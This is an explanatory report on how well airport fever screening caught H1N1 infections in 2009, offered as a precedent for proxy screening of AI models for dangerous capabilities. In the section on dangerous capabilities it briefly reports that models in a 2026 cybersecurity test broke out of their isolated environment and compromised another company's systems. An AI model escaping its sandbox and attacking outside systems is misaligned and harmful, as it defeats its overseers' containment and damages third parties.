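# Airport fever screening in the 2009 swine flu pandemic as a precedent for proxy screening of AI systems for dangerous capabilities

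## Airport fever screening in 2009 and the idea of a proxy screen

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, A(H1N1), which newspapers called swine flu, began to spread from Mexico and the United States to the rest of the world, mostly by air. Within a year it had reached more than 200 countries and territories and killed at least 17,483 people, counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, according to the World Health Organization's *Weekly epidemiological record* (2010). Many governments checked arriving airport passengers for fever, often with thermal cameras, and sent anyone who seemed feverish to a nurse or doctor, but most infected travellers passed the check.

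A fever check of this sort is a proxy screen, a quick test given to everyone that measures a sign correlated with the target instead of the target itself. The companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, also use proxy screens. They cannot study every AI model in depth for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They first check for signs that are easy to measure, such as a large amount of computation used in training, and closely study only the models that show them. The 2009 fever checks are a possible precedent for screening AI models because epidemiologists have worked out, for several airports, which cases the checks detected and which they missed.

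### Who screened, and for how long

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 25 April 2009 (Menucci, *WHO response to pandemic (H1N1) 2009*, 2009). Singapore acted the next day, before it had any known cases. The Ministry of Health's *Cases of Human Swine Influenza in United States and Mexico (26 April)* (2009) announced thermal scanners for flights from the United States from 11 p.m. that night, and for all arriving air passengers from 8 a.m. on 27 April. A week later, Singapore was extending the checks to its land crossings, though the ministry acknowledged in its *Update on Influenza A (H1N1-2009) (2 May)* that the measures would "not completely prevent" the virus from entering.

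Japan ran one of the strictest programmes. From 28 April to 21 May, quarantine officers boarded direct flights from Mexico, Canada and the mainland United States and pointed handheld scanners at passengers in the cabin (Sakaguchi, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2012, *Assessment of Border Control Measures and Community Containment Measures Used in Japan*). From 22 May to 18 June, they did most of this screening in the terminal. The fixed cameras at Narita, the country's largest international airport, stayed in use much longer, and all 9.1 million passengers who entered Japan there between September 2009 and January 2010 walked past them (Nishiura and Kamiya, 2011, *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*).

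Auckland's airport screened arriving passengers without cameras from 27 April to 22 June. Cabin crew and signs asked sick passengers to come forward, and health officials watched for people who looked ill (Hale, Hoskins and Baker, 2012, *Screening for Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09, Auckland International Airport, New Zealand*).

Cowling, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Entry screening to delay local transmission of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)*, searched official websites and news reports to find out how 26 nations with more than 100 confirmed cases each had screened arrivals. Thirteen used thermal scanners and five did no entry screening. Most of those that screened had begun by 1 May. Of the 56 governments that answered a WHO questionnaire, 18 had routinely screened arrivals for infectious disease before the pandemic, and 34 did so between 20 April and 31 July. Screening was most common in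 Asia and the Pacific. All five respondents in WHO's South-East Asia region screened, as did 13 of 15 in the Western Pacific, compared with 8 of 25 in Europe. Among the 17 governments that gave details of their methods, the number that took passengers' temperatures rose from 5 to 16, and 14 of those 16 used thermal scanners. No government in WHO's African or Eastern Mediterranean regions replied, so the results are not globally representative.

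### Why fever, and why the cameras were already there

Several governments had already used infrared scanning at their borders in response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread from China to some 30 countries in 2002 and 2003. Bell (2004) called the scanning "a novel technology" in *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*. *Fever Screening and Detection of Febrile Arrivals at an International Airport* reports that South Korea put thermal cameras into thirteen quarantine stations during the outbreak. Narita has had fixed cameras since 2003 and had been using them for six years when the new influenza arrived.

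Fever was an obvious sign to screen for. It is a diagnostic criterion for both SARS and influenza-like illness, as Nishiura and Kamiya point out, and a camera can check for it without touching anyone or stopping the queue. Officers could not have swabbed all of the roughly 40,000 to 50,000 passengers who entered Japan through Narita on an ordinary day. Even in the strict phase, they gave the rapid influenza test to only 805 of the roughly 472,000 passengers and crew who arrived from the three affected countries. The laboratory materials for confirming the new strain did not become available until 29 April, a day after the screening started.

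The cameras had no record of success. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (2006), by a WHO writing group, reports that temperature-sensing devices in four Asian locations and Canada checked more than 35 million entering travellers during the SARS outbreak and detected nobody with SARS. This is weak evidence against fever as a sign, since very few people with SARS were travelling, but it is no evidence in its favour.

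Fever screening suits SARS better than it suits influenza. *Unknown Disease Outbreaks Detection* cites a series of 36 probable SARS patients in Taiwan, all of whom had a fever on admission. The figure somewhat overstates how reliable a sign fever is, because these people were already ill enough for hospital and doctors used fever to decide who counted as a SARS case. Timing matters more, because people with SARS do not appear to pass it on before they have symptoms, and they are most infectious in the second week of illness, around when they are sickest. A check that finds the visibly ill therefore finds most of the people who could infect others that day. Selvey, Antão and Hall (2015), in *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans*, still advise against border screening for SARS. Its incubation period can last up to 12 days, so an infected traveller can easily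 land before falling ill, and infected travellers are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false.

Influenza is harder to detect this way. The 2006 review estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of seasonal infections may cause no illness. Adults can begin to shed virus a day or two before they feel sick, though in smaller amounts, and shedding peaks within the first three days of illness. The incubation period averages two days, longer than almost any flight. *Epidemiology of Travel-associated Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Infection in 116 Patients, Singapore* notes that a scanner can detect only passengers who fall ill before leaving the plane and have a fever high enough for the device to register.

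### The World Health Organization's advice

WHO did not recommend entry screening, either before or during the pandemic. Its position, set out in the 2006 review, was that countries should give travellers health notices and consider screening people as they left affected countries, where fewer travellers would need checking and more of the alarms would be correct. It allowed for entry screening in some circumstances, including in isolated places still free of infection, such as islands, and in countries with little capacity to find cases at home. Several of the countries most eager to screen in 2009 were island states, so this exception was not trivial.

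In 2009 WHO's advice to the public was blunter. China Daily's *About A(H1N1) Influenza* (2009), a reprint of WHO's questions and answers for travellers, answers "No" to whether WHO recommended screening at entry and exit points, because screening would not reduce the spread of the disease. Menucci, a WHO adviser on ports and airports, listed the reasons: some infected people never develop a fever, others are still incubating the virus or have no symptoms, scanners produce false positives and false negatives, and screening takes many staff. He also granted that screening raised public awareness and might detect a few early cases. Cowling and colleagues write that governments began to screen "following guidance by WHO", which is hard to reconcile with these documents.

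The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such measures, left the decision to national authorities, and many decided otherwise. India's government decided to install thermal scanners at all its international airports. The Hindu reported that WHO's representative in the country publicly disagreed, though on narrower grounds than headquarters, because he thought scanners were useful at the start of an outbreak but of little use once the virus was spreading locally.

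WHO has since taken a firmer position. In its guideline on epidemic and pandemic influenza, WHO (2026) makes a strong recommendation against screening travellers for symptoms, whether by temperature check, observation or health form. It rates the certainty of the underlying evidence as very low, and the recommendation does not cover other diseases, such as Ebola.

### The parts of a proxy screen

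A proxy screen has six parts and can fail at any of them. The table lists each part with the corresponding arrangement at Narita.

| Part | What it is | At Narita in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the screen is meant to find | Infection with the new influenza virus |
| Sign | What the screen measures in place of the target | Fever |
| Instrument | The device or procedure that reads the sign | An infrared camera, which reads the temperature of the skin |
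| Alarm threshold | The reading at or above which the screen flags a case | A skin reading of 35.4°C (from September) |
| Follow-up test | The slower, more accurate test for flagged cases | A thermometer and an examination; in the spring, a rapid influenza test for those who met the criteria, then a laboratory test of any influenza A positive |
| What an unflagged case may do | The freedom that follows from passing | Enter the country |

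Passengers at Narita also filled out a health form, and anyone who reported symptoms could go to the follow-up test even if they had not set off the camera.

The governments that described their methods to WHO chose fever thresholds ranging from 37.0°C to 38.5°C, so a passenger at 37.8°C would have been a suspected case in some countries but not in others. All 17 governments did some further examination of flagged passengers, but only four tested for influenza at the point of entry.

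In Japan, every arriving passenger received a card that certified they had completed entry screening and had instructions to contact a health centre if symptoms developed. Until 21 May, public health centres also telephoned passengers from the affected countries for a week or more after arrival, so monitoring continued after they had passed the camera. Later, the centres mostly called only the companions of known cases.

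Four numbers describe how well a screen performs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 passengers land and 1,000 of them are infected. The base rate, the share of all screened cases that have the target (here, infection), is 10 per cent. The screen flags 300 of the infected passengers, so its sensitivity, the share of cases with the target that it flags, is 30 per cent. The 700 infected passengers it misses are false negatives. It flags 900 of the 9,000 uninfected passengers and leaves 8,100 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of cases without the target that it leaves unflagged, is 90 per cent. Of the 1,200 passengers sent to the follow-up test, 300 are infected, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the target, is 25 per cent.

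If only 100 of the 10,000 passengers are infected, the same camera at the same threshold has the same sensitivity and specificity. It now flags 30 infected people and 990 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value drops to about 3 per cent. The doctors see almost as many passengers as before but find a tenth as many cases. Real base rates in the spring of 2009 were even lower. A lower alarm threshold would catch more of the infected but also send more healthy people to the doctors.

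A published sensitivity figure applies only to the particular target that was measured. *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) collects many results for thermal cameras, most of which measure how well a camera detects fever. Even a camera that detected every fever could miss most people with influenza.

### Dangerous capabilities in AI models

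AI screening is meant to detect dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could substantially help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno treats a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". On this view, the danger depends partly on who has the model. Instructions for a laboratory procedure are little help to someone without a laboratory, but may be a lot of help to a trained team that lacks one piece of knowledge. A model can have dangerous capabilities without being misaligned, which means tending to act against its developers' intentions, because a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user.

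The most direct test is to compare how far people get with the model and without it, which takes time, money and laboratories. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-step biological task, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Studies of written work are cheaper to run. One found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Some direct tests are themselves hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No safe test can fully reproduce a classified network or a real crisis, and results vary with the prompts,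 tools and time that testers allow. Developers and regulators therefore use indirect measures that they can check quickly for every model: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), scores on general tests, and automated sets of questions.

The comparison between these signs and a passenger's temperature has to be tested part by part, and it might not hold. Airports screened millions of people, nearly all of them healthy, whereas the most capable AI models are few and a large share of them may have a dangerous capability. A laboratory test can usually settle whether a passenger has influenza, but the follow-up test for a model is uncertain, and a model can have a dangerous capability to varying degrees.

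## How many infected travellers the airports caught

No airport tested every passenger for the virus in 2009, so nobody could count the infected travellers who got through. Researchers later estimated the number from people who fell ill after landing and tested positive. By these estimates, border screening caught about 6 per cent of infected travellers in Sydney, Auckland and Japan, about 13 per cent in Singapore, and up to 37 per cent in mainland China.

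### Sydney

Nurses opened two clinics at Sydney Airport on 27 April. Arriving international passengers filled out a health declaration card that asked about symptoms and contact with known cases, and thermal cameras checked them for temperatures of around 38°C. Nurses assessed anyone who reported symptoms or set off a camera, and swabbed those who met the official definition of a suspected case.

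*Airport arrivals screening during pandemic (H1N1) 2009 influenza in New South Wales* (Gunaratnam, Tobin and colleagues, 2014) covers the screening results from 28 April to 18 June, when an estimated 625,147 passengers arrived. Screening flagged 5,845 of them as ill or feverish, and three of those had the new virus. State records of confirmed cases included 45 people who had caught the virus overseas and had probably come through the airport.

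| | Infected | Not known to be infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 5,842 | 5,845 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 619,260 | 619,302 |
| Total | 45 | 625,102 | 625,147 |

Screening caught 3 of 45 infected travellers, a sensitivity of 6.67 per cent. With so few cases the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 18.3 per cent. Specificity was about 99.1 per cent, but only about 7 in 100,000 passengers had the virus, so only about one in 1,950 of those flagged was infected. Screening still did better than chance, since picking the same number of passengers (5,845) at random would have found less than half a case on average.

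Some of the 42 missed travellers may have seen a nurse. Until 22 May the definition of a suspected case covered only people with a feverish respiratory illness who had recently been in Mexico, the United States or Canada, or in close contact with a known case. An infected passenger from elsewhere could have reported a cough, seen a nurse and left without a swab.

Of the 557 people in New South Wales with confirmed infections in this period, emergency departments found 290 (52.1 per cent), general practices 135 (24.2 per cent) and the airport three (0.5 per cent). It is fairer to compare the airport's three with the 45 imported cases, because many of the 557 caught the virus in Australia and no border check could have found them.

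### Auckland and the estimate of missed cases

In Auckland, Hale and colleagues followed 456,518 travellers through each step of the screening. Staff referred 406 for medical assessment, and 109 of those met the case definition and had a swab. The researchers could find laboratory results for only 89 of the 109, and four of those were positive.

The researchers then estimated how many infected people had passed through the airport. New Zealand confirmed 312 cases during the screening period. Of the country's first 100 cases, 32 per cent had caught the virus overseas, and 69 per cent of international arrivals came through Auckland. Multiplying the three numbers (312 × 0.32 × 0.69) gives about 69 infected travellers. Screening caught 4 of them, a sensitivity of 5.8 per cent (confidence interval 2.3 to 14.0 per cent).

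This calculation has errors in both directions. The share of cases from overseas fell as the virus spread within New Zealand, so applying the early figure of 32 per cent to all 312 cases probably overestimates the imported cases and makes the screening look worse than it was. But the case count probably missed most people who caught the virus overseas, because they had a mild illness and did not see a doctor, or saw one who did not diagnose it. Hale and colleagues think the missed cases are the larger error, and that the true sensitivity was therefore below 5.8 per cent.

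Every estimate of this kind includes all the cases caught at the airport, but includes a missed case only if the traveller later sees a doctor and is tested. If doctors in New South Wales diagnosed only half of the infected travellers whom the airport missed, the true number missed would be 84 instead of 42, and the sensitivity would fall from 6.67 to 3.4 per cent. If they diagnosed a quarter, it would be 1.8 per cent. Travellers who never felt ill are almost entirely absent from the figures.

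### Japan

Sakaguchi and colleagues counted 151 people in Japan who fell ill with the new influenza within a week of travelling abroad, between 28 April and 18 June. Border measures caught ten of them, or 6.6 per cent. Entry screening found nine. The tenth was a student who had travelled with the first three cases and fell ill in quarantine the day after landing. The border data come only from Narita, but that airport handled 95 per cent of flights from the affected countries. Some of the 151 may have caught the virus after they got home.

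The strict checks did not cover flights from Hawaii or the Philippines, yet 60 of the 141 missed cases had been in one of those places. Border screening caught 10 (12 per cent) of the 83 infected people who had been in Canada or the mainland United States. The list of affected countries was also a proxy for infection, and it was out of date within weeks.

Twenty-four of the missed travellers already had symptoms when they landed, and their records show that the airports often missed infections even after screening had picked the traveller out. Twelve had temperatures of 38°C or higher. Five tested negative on a rapid influenza test at the airport, but the test detected only 53.5 per cent of infections with the new virus. A camera picked out a 41-year-old man with a temperature of 39°C who had declared no symptoms. He had come from the Philippines, so doctors suspected dengue fever and tested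 him for that but not for influenza.

The health centres telephoned 129,546 arrivals and found three cases. When they cut the list to 746 people, mainly companions of known cases, they found five. Infection was far more common in the smaller group, and staff had less than a hundredth as many people to follow.

### Singapore

*Epidemiology of Travel-associated Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Infection in 116 Patients, Singapore* covers patients with imported infections at Tan Tock Seng Hospital, the city's designated screening centre for adults. Airport doctors had referred 15 of the 116 (12.9 per cent), and thermal cameras had detected a fever in 14 of those 15 (12.1 per cent of the 116). Doctors in the community referred 50, and the other 51 came to the hospital on their own. Later reviews give Singapore's result either as 15 cases out of 116, which counts all the airport referrals, or as 12 per cent,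 which counts only the fevers detected by the cameras.

Forty-six of the patients fell ill before landing, 29 of them before boarding. The paper estimates that the cameras detected 40 per cent of travellers with symptoms, but by its own counts they detected 14 of the 46, or 30 per cent.

Patients caught at the airport went into isolation sooner, after 0.76 days on average, compared with 1.58 days for those referred by community doctors and 1.85 days for those who came on their own. Viral shedding peaks early in the illness, so a day's difference matters, but the airport caught only about one imported case in eight.

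### China's higher figure

Mainland China had the best recorded result. *Transmission Dynamics, Border Entry Screening, and School Holidays* (Yu, Cauchemez and colleagues, 2012) reports that border screening caught 37 per cent of 932 confirmed cases in international travellers. About half fell ill a day or more after they arrived, so a symptom check on arrival could not have caught them. Screening caught 74 per cent of those who had symptoms by the day they arrived. The comparable share in Japan was 9 out of 33, or 27 per cent.

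Chinese officials tested travellers much more readily than Japanese officials did. According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, China required only a temperature above 37.5°C or a single respiratory symptom to run a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. Japan required a temperature above 38°C, or two symptoms plus travel to an affected country, and started with the less sensitive rapid test. This probably explains much of the gap, though the countries may also have differed in how many missed cases they later found. Yu and colleagues treat 37 per cent as an upper limit, since travellers with mild infections often did not seek care.

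| Programme | Thermal cameras | Caught at the border | Known imported cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Yes | 3 | about 45 | 6.7% |
| Auckland | No | 4 | about 69 | 5.8% |
| Japan | Yes | 10 | 151 | 6.6% |
| Singapore | Yes | 15 | 116 | 12.9% |
| Mainland China | Yes | about 345 | 932 | 37% |

Hong Kong also caught about a third of its confirmed imported cases, according to a health official whom Cowling and colleagues cite. South Korea's quarantine stations found 372 infected travellers between late May and December. The share caught is unknown because Choi, Lee and Choi could not tell how many of the 372 also appeared in local reports (*Epidemiological Characteristics of Imported Influenza A (H1N1) Cases during the 2009 Pandemic*, 2012).

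The number of cases found per million passengers is a poor measure of sensitivity, because it depends on how many passengers are infected as well as on how good the screening is. Kelly, Priest and colleagues (2011), in *We should not be complacent about our population-based public health response*, criticise China's thermal screening for finding only 14 cases per million. Sydney found about 5 per million and Narita about 19, but China caught a much larger share of its known cases than either.

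### What the cameras contributed

These percentages describe whole programmes, which used nurses, declaration cards and airline reports as well as thermal cameras, so they don't measure how well the cameras worked on their own. Auckland did about as well without cameras as Sydney did with them, although both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

Cameras found very few of the passengers whom Australian nurses assessed. At Sydney, 1,296 passengers needed further assessment. Declaration cards identified 1,144 of them and cameras identified 11, or 0.85 per cent. (The published breakdown does not account for 106 of the 1,296.) The Australian Department of Health's *Review of Australia’s Health Sector Response to Pandemic (H1N1) 2009* (2011) has a similar result for the whole country. Between 28 April and 1 June, border staff identified 15,457 unwell travellers:

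| How staff identified the traveller | Travellers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health declaration card | 12,958 | 84% |
| Report from the airline | 2,011 | 13% |
| Other | 408 | 2.5% |
| Thermal camera | 80 | 0.5% |

The department describes the 15,457 as about 13 per cent of arrivals, but roughly 28,500 passengers landed each day, so the correct figure is about 1.5 per cent.

These counts may somewhat understate how many unwell travellers the cameras detected. Each traveller appears under only one method, so a feverish passenger who had also ticked a box on the card may count as a card case. The counts are also of unwell people, very few of whom had the new influenza. In Queensland, nurses assessed 780 passengers, tested 52 and found four infections. Kelly and colleagues report that similar screening at Perth found none.

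Japan's cases also suggest that the cameras played a small part. Only two of the nine people caught at entry had a temperature above 38°C, and the other seven were at 37.2°C or below. One of them, a five-year-old boy, had been diagnosed in the United States before he flew. Singapore is the exception, because cameras had flagged nearly everyone its airport doctors referred. Its 12 per cent is the only one of these figures that comes close to measuring what cameras caught, though it too leaves out unreported infections.

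### Whether screening delayed the epidemic

A screen that misses most cases could still be useful if it slowed the epidemic, giving governments time to prepare hospitals or order vaccine. To look for such a delay, Cowling and colleagues measured the time in 26 nations between the first confirmed imported case and the first confirmed case that nobody could trace to travel. The gap averaged 14 days in the five nations that did not screen and 21 days in the 13 that used thermal cameras, a difference of 7 days (95 per cent confidence interval −6 to 23). For the other methods and combinations, the average extra delay was between 7 and 12 days, and every confidence interval included zero.

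Even this modest result depends on which average is used. The median interval was 22 days both in the nations without screening and in those with cameras. The comparison group is also tiny, and nations that screened may have done more to isolate patients and trace their contacts, which would make screening look more effective than it was. They may also have had better surveillance and detected local spread sooner, which would make it look less effective.

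The virus may have reached some countries before screening began. Kelly and colleagues argue that it was almost certainly spreading in the Australian state of Victoria by around late April, when scientists first identified it in North America. The Australian Department of Health counts 24 days between the start of border measures and official recognition of widespread local transmission, but it attributes this delay more to containment inside the country than to screening arrivals.

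Mathematical models show why screening with low sensitivity delays an epidemic so little. Hale and colleagues cite a model in which a country has to stop 90 per cent of imported infections to gain a week and a half. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, a systematic review, includes a 2008 model by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga in which stopping 90 per cent of imported cases delays the epidemic by 11.5 days on average, 99 per cent by 23 days, and 99.9 per cent by 35 days.

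The pattern follows from exponential growth. If a country stops a share *s* of imported cases, the remaining cases need time to grow back to the number there would have been without screening. When cases double every *T* days, that time is

delay = *T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)).

Each tenfold cut in the cases that get through therefore adds the same delay, about 11.5 days in this model, based on a doubling time of about 3.5 days. Stopping half the cases adds only one doubling time. If we generously assume that nobody caught at the airport infected anyone else, the formula gives a delay of about eight hours for Sydney's sensitivity of 6.67 per cent.

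Cases in China doubled more slowly, every 8.7 days, and Yu and colleagues estimate that stopping 37 per cent of imported cases delayed the epidemic there by at most 4 days. The formula gives nearly 6 days with the same inputs. They also point out that the epidemic followed a similar course in the United Kingdom, which did not screen at its borders.

*Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a later review, found only two epidemiological studies of whether screening delays an epidemic, one by Cowling and colleagues and one by Yu and colleagues. A delay can also be unhelpful if it pushes an epidemic from summer into winter, when influenza spreads more easily and more people may fall ill at once.

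### Costs and other benefits

The New South Wales Ministry of Health estimated that staffing the airport clinics cost about A$50,000 for each case found. For three cases, that comes to roughly A$150,000, a small sum for a state government. The demand on trained people's time was more serious. According to the Australian Department of Health, nurses and other public health staff for the airports came from the same limited pool that traced contacts and ran the rest of the pandemic response. Narita's quarantine station had about 200 staff working and borrowed more from other airports, ports, national hospitals and the armed forces. In the weeks when they checked passengers on board, they screened 206,037 people and found four cases.

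Thermal cameras were also an ongoing expense. Australia bought its 25 cameras in 2004 for pandemic planning and added screens and protective cases in 2008. The cameras were back in storage by late 2010, according to the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2010).

Supporters also defend screening on grounds other than the number of cases it catches. Visible checks may reassure the public, teach travellers what to do if they fall ill, and discourage sick people from flying. Sensitivity figures measure none of these benefits, and they leave out anyone who cancelled a trip because of the checks. Still, the 29 patients in Singapore who boarded while ill show that the deterrent was far from complete. There was also political pressure to screen. *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response* argues that it would have been "untenable"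 for Hong Kong not to screen, after its experience of bird flu in 1997 and SARS in 2003.

In research for the Australian government in June 2009, travellers responded well to the border measures, which they saw as a sign that the government was protecting the community. About two-thirds said the information they received had made them think about pandemic influenza since they got home. A third named the declaration card as the measure with the most impact and 22 per cent named the in-flight announcements, compared with 17 per cent for the cameras.

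The card also had a tear-off health notice, which travellers were to keep for 14 days and show to a doctor if they fell ill. It recorded seat numbers and contact details so officials could trace people who had sat near a case. A government can inform travellers with cards and announcements alone. Selvey and colleagues recommend this in their review, along with better information for local doctors, who found most of the cases.

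## Why fever and the cameras missed infected people

A thermal camera could catch an infected traveller only if the traveller had a fever at the gate and the camera registered it. The share of infected travellers caught in this way is therefore a product:

share caught through fever = share with a fever at the gate × share of those fevers that the camera registers.

Nishiura and Kamiya estimated the share of infected people at Narita who had a fever, using the nine people whom entry screening had found to have the new virus in the spring of 2009. They also estimated the share of feverish people whom the cameras detected, using 1,049 passengers whom officers examined between September 2009 and January 2010. For each passenger, they compared the camera reading with that of an underarm thermometer. The results depend on what temperature counts as a fever.

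| Temperature that counts as a fever | Infected travellers with a fever | Fevers the cameras registered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5°C | 22.2% | 58.3% | 13% |
| 38.0°C | 22.2% | 50.8% | 11% |
| 38.5°C | 11.1% | 70.4% | 8% |

At 38.0°C, fever screening would catch about one infected traveller in nine. Multiplying the share of infected travellers who had a fever, 22.2 per cent, by the highest camera figure, 70.4 per cent, gives 16 per cent, but those two numbers use different definitions of fever. Even a perfect camera would have caught only 22 per cent of infected travellers, because the rest had no fever to detect.

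The formula assumes that cameras detect fevers from influenza as well as they detect other fevers. It also leaves out infected travellers who have no fever but are flagged by mistake. At 38.0°C the Narita cameras had a specificity of 81.7 per cent, so they would flag about 18 per cent of infected travellers without a fever. Those flagged by mistake would make up 14 per cent of all infected travellers, more than the 11 per cent flagged because they had a fever. A follow-up temperature check would clear them, so they count as caught only if the follow-up tests for something other than fever.

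All these figures are rough. With two of nine people feverish, the confidence interval runs from 0 to about 56 per cent, which at 38.0°C puts the product anywhere between 0 and 28 per cent. The sample also probably overstates how common fever was among infected travellers, because officers mostly tested people who met Japan's criteria for fever or respiratory symptoms, and infected passengers who felt well had little chance of being included.

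The camera figures have a similar problem. Of the 1,049 passengers, 930 had set off a camera. A feverish passenger whom the cameras missed could enter the sample only by reporting symptoms or accompanying someone who did, which would make the cameras look better than they were. But the sample also included few people with clearly normal temperatures, which may make the cameras look worse. Among the 285 passengers who reported symptoms themselves, the cameras detected between 74 and 81 per cent of fevers, which raises the product to between 8 and 18 per cent. In Singapore, cameras detected 12 per cent of the known imported cases, which is within that range.

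### Infected travellers without a fever

Most studies of influenza patients start with people who are already ill, so they cannot show how often infection causes no illness. In volunteer experiments, researchers deliberately infect people and watch all of them. *Time Lines of Infection and Disease in Human Influenza* (Carrat, Vergu and colleagues, 2008) combined 56 such experiments, covering 1,280 healthy participants, nearly all young or middle-aged adults. Most received the virus as nasal drops and then spent about a week in isolation with daily examinations.

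Of those infected, 66.9 per cent developed symptoms, and only 34.9 per cent had a temperature of 37.8°C or above at any point. The share with a temperature that high was 37.0 per cent for influenza A(H1N1) and 7.5 per cent for influenza B. The 2009 virus is also an A(H1N1) virus, but the review predates the pandemic and covers older strains.

In *Characterisation of a wild-type influenza (A/H1N1) virus strain* (2015), Watson, Francis and colleagues gave 29 volunteers the 2009 virus and took their temperatures every four hours during the day. Seven of the 29 (24 per cent) had a reading above 37.7°C, but not all the volunteers became infected. Nasal washes from 16 contained the virus, and even if all seven with a fever were in that group, fewer than half of the group had one.

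Volunteer studies may not match natural infection. In *Heterogeneous and Dynamic Prevalence of Asymptomatic Influenza Virus Infections*, Leung and Cowling (2018) object to combining volunteer studies with others, because the severity of the illness depends on how the virus enters the body and possibly on the dose. Natural infections seem to cause symptoms more often. In *Asymptomatic and mildly symptomatic influenza virus infections by season*, Biddle, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) followed American households in which one person had influenza. Of the 426 relatives and housemates who caught it, 8 per cent had no symptoms. But another 29 per cent had symptoms too mild or too few to count as influenza-like illness, which normally means a fever with a cough or sore throat.

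*Prevalence of asymptomatic influenza A virus infection in human and animal populations* (Abedin, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues, 2026) drew on 88 human studies and estimated that 21 per cent of infections cause no symptoms and 40 per cent fall short of influenza-like illness. Results varied so widely across the studies that these averages mean little on their own. Still, the household study also found that around 40 per cent of infections fall short of influenza-like illness, though its figure for infections without symptoms was different. Mild illness without a fever may therefore account for as many missed cases as infection without symptoms.

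Fever is much more common in doctors' records. In an American series cited by Nishiura and Kamiya, 94 per cent of confirmed 2009 cases had a fever. Priest, Duncan and colleagues (2011) explain in *Thermal Image Scanning for Influenza Border Screening* that such figures are too high for an airport because doctors often use fever to decide whom to test, so infected people without one never enter the records. Where fever was not a condition for testing, it was less common even among the very ill. In one hospital series cited in the paper, 39 per cent of patients with the 2009 virus never reached 37.8°C during their stay.

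A camera would detect fever in an even smaller share of infected people, because it takes a single reading, whereas the volunteer studies count a fever at any time during the infection. Fever and other whole-body symptoms peaked about two days after infection and faded sooner than coughs and runny noses, so a traveller who has been coughing for five days may still have influenza but no longer have a fever.

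#### Travellers who had not yet fallen ill

Chinese and Singaporean records show that many infected travellers landed before their illness began. Yu and colleagues found that, of the 464 imported cases in China who arrived with symptoms, 405 had fever. Those 405 were only 43 per cent of all 932 known imported cases, so a check for fever alone would have missed more than half of them even with perfect instruments.

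In Singapore, passengers on longer journeys were more likely to fall ill before landing. The table covers the 87 patients who were well when they boarded, with figures from *Epidemiology of Travel-associated Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Infection in 116 Patients, Singapore*.

| Length of journey | Fell ill before landing | Average time from landing to illness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 0% | 3.5 days |
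| 3 to 6 hours | 14% | 1.7 days |
| 6 to 15 hours | 29% | 1.0 day |
| Over 15 hours | 33% | 0.8 days |

In late May, most of Singapore's patients had caught the virus in the United States, but by the second half of June most had caught it in South-East Asia, a short flight away. Fewer infected passengers had time to develop a fever before landing, so the cameras became less useful within a month.

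The Singapore data also allow a rough check of the formula. About 40 per cent of the patients had symptoms on landing, and 61 per cent of all the patients had a temperature above 37.8°C when a hospital doctor examined them. If 61 per cent of those with symptoms on landing had a fever at the gate, about 24 per cent of all the patients would have had one. Multiplying this by Narita's camera figures for 37.5°C and 38.0°C gives an expected detection rate of 12 to 14 per cent, and Singapore's cameras detected 12 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the hospital took temperatures later and the camera figures come from Japan.

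Fever screening works worst at the start of an epidemic, when governments most want it. *Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology* (Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith, 2015) explains that a higher proportion of infected travellers are still incubating the disease at that stage. If infections double every three and a half days, half of all infections so far are less than three and a half days old, and many of those people are not yet ill. Once the epidemic stops growing, a larger share of infected travellers have had time to develop a fever.

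A mathematical model of traveller screening covers six diseases, including the 2009 influenza. It assumes that cameras detect 70 per cent of fevers and that a quarter of travellers who know they have been exposed say so on a form. Even with that much detection and disclosure, arrival screening in the model missed between half and three-quarters of the infected travellers who completed their flights. The model may underestimate the share missed for influenza, because it takes its fever rate from identified cases, who are more likely to have a fever than other infected people.

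#### Medicine, and the people who stayed at home

Five of the nine infected travellers at Narita had taken cold or cough medicine that contained a fever-reducing drug, starting between 20 hours and two days before they arrived. Seven other travellers detected there had different influenza viruses, and five of them had also taken such medicine. These drugs lower a person's temperature without removing the infection. Gostic and colleagues note that passengers may use them to hide a fever from officials, but their use at Narita can be explained without that motive, because people with a cold commonly take something for it before a long flight.

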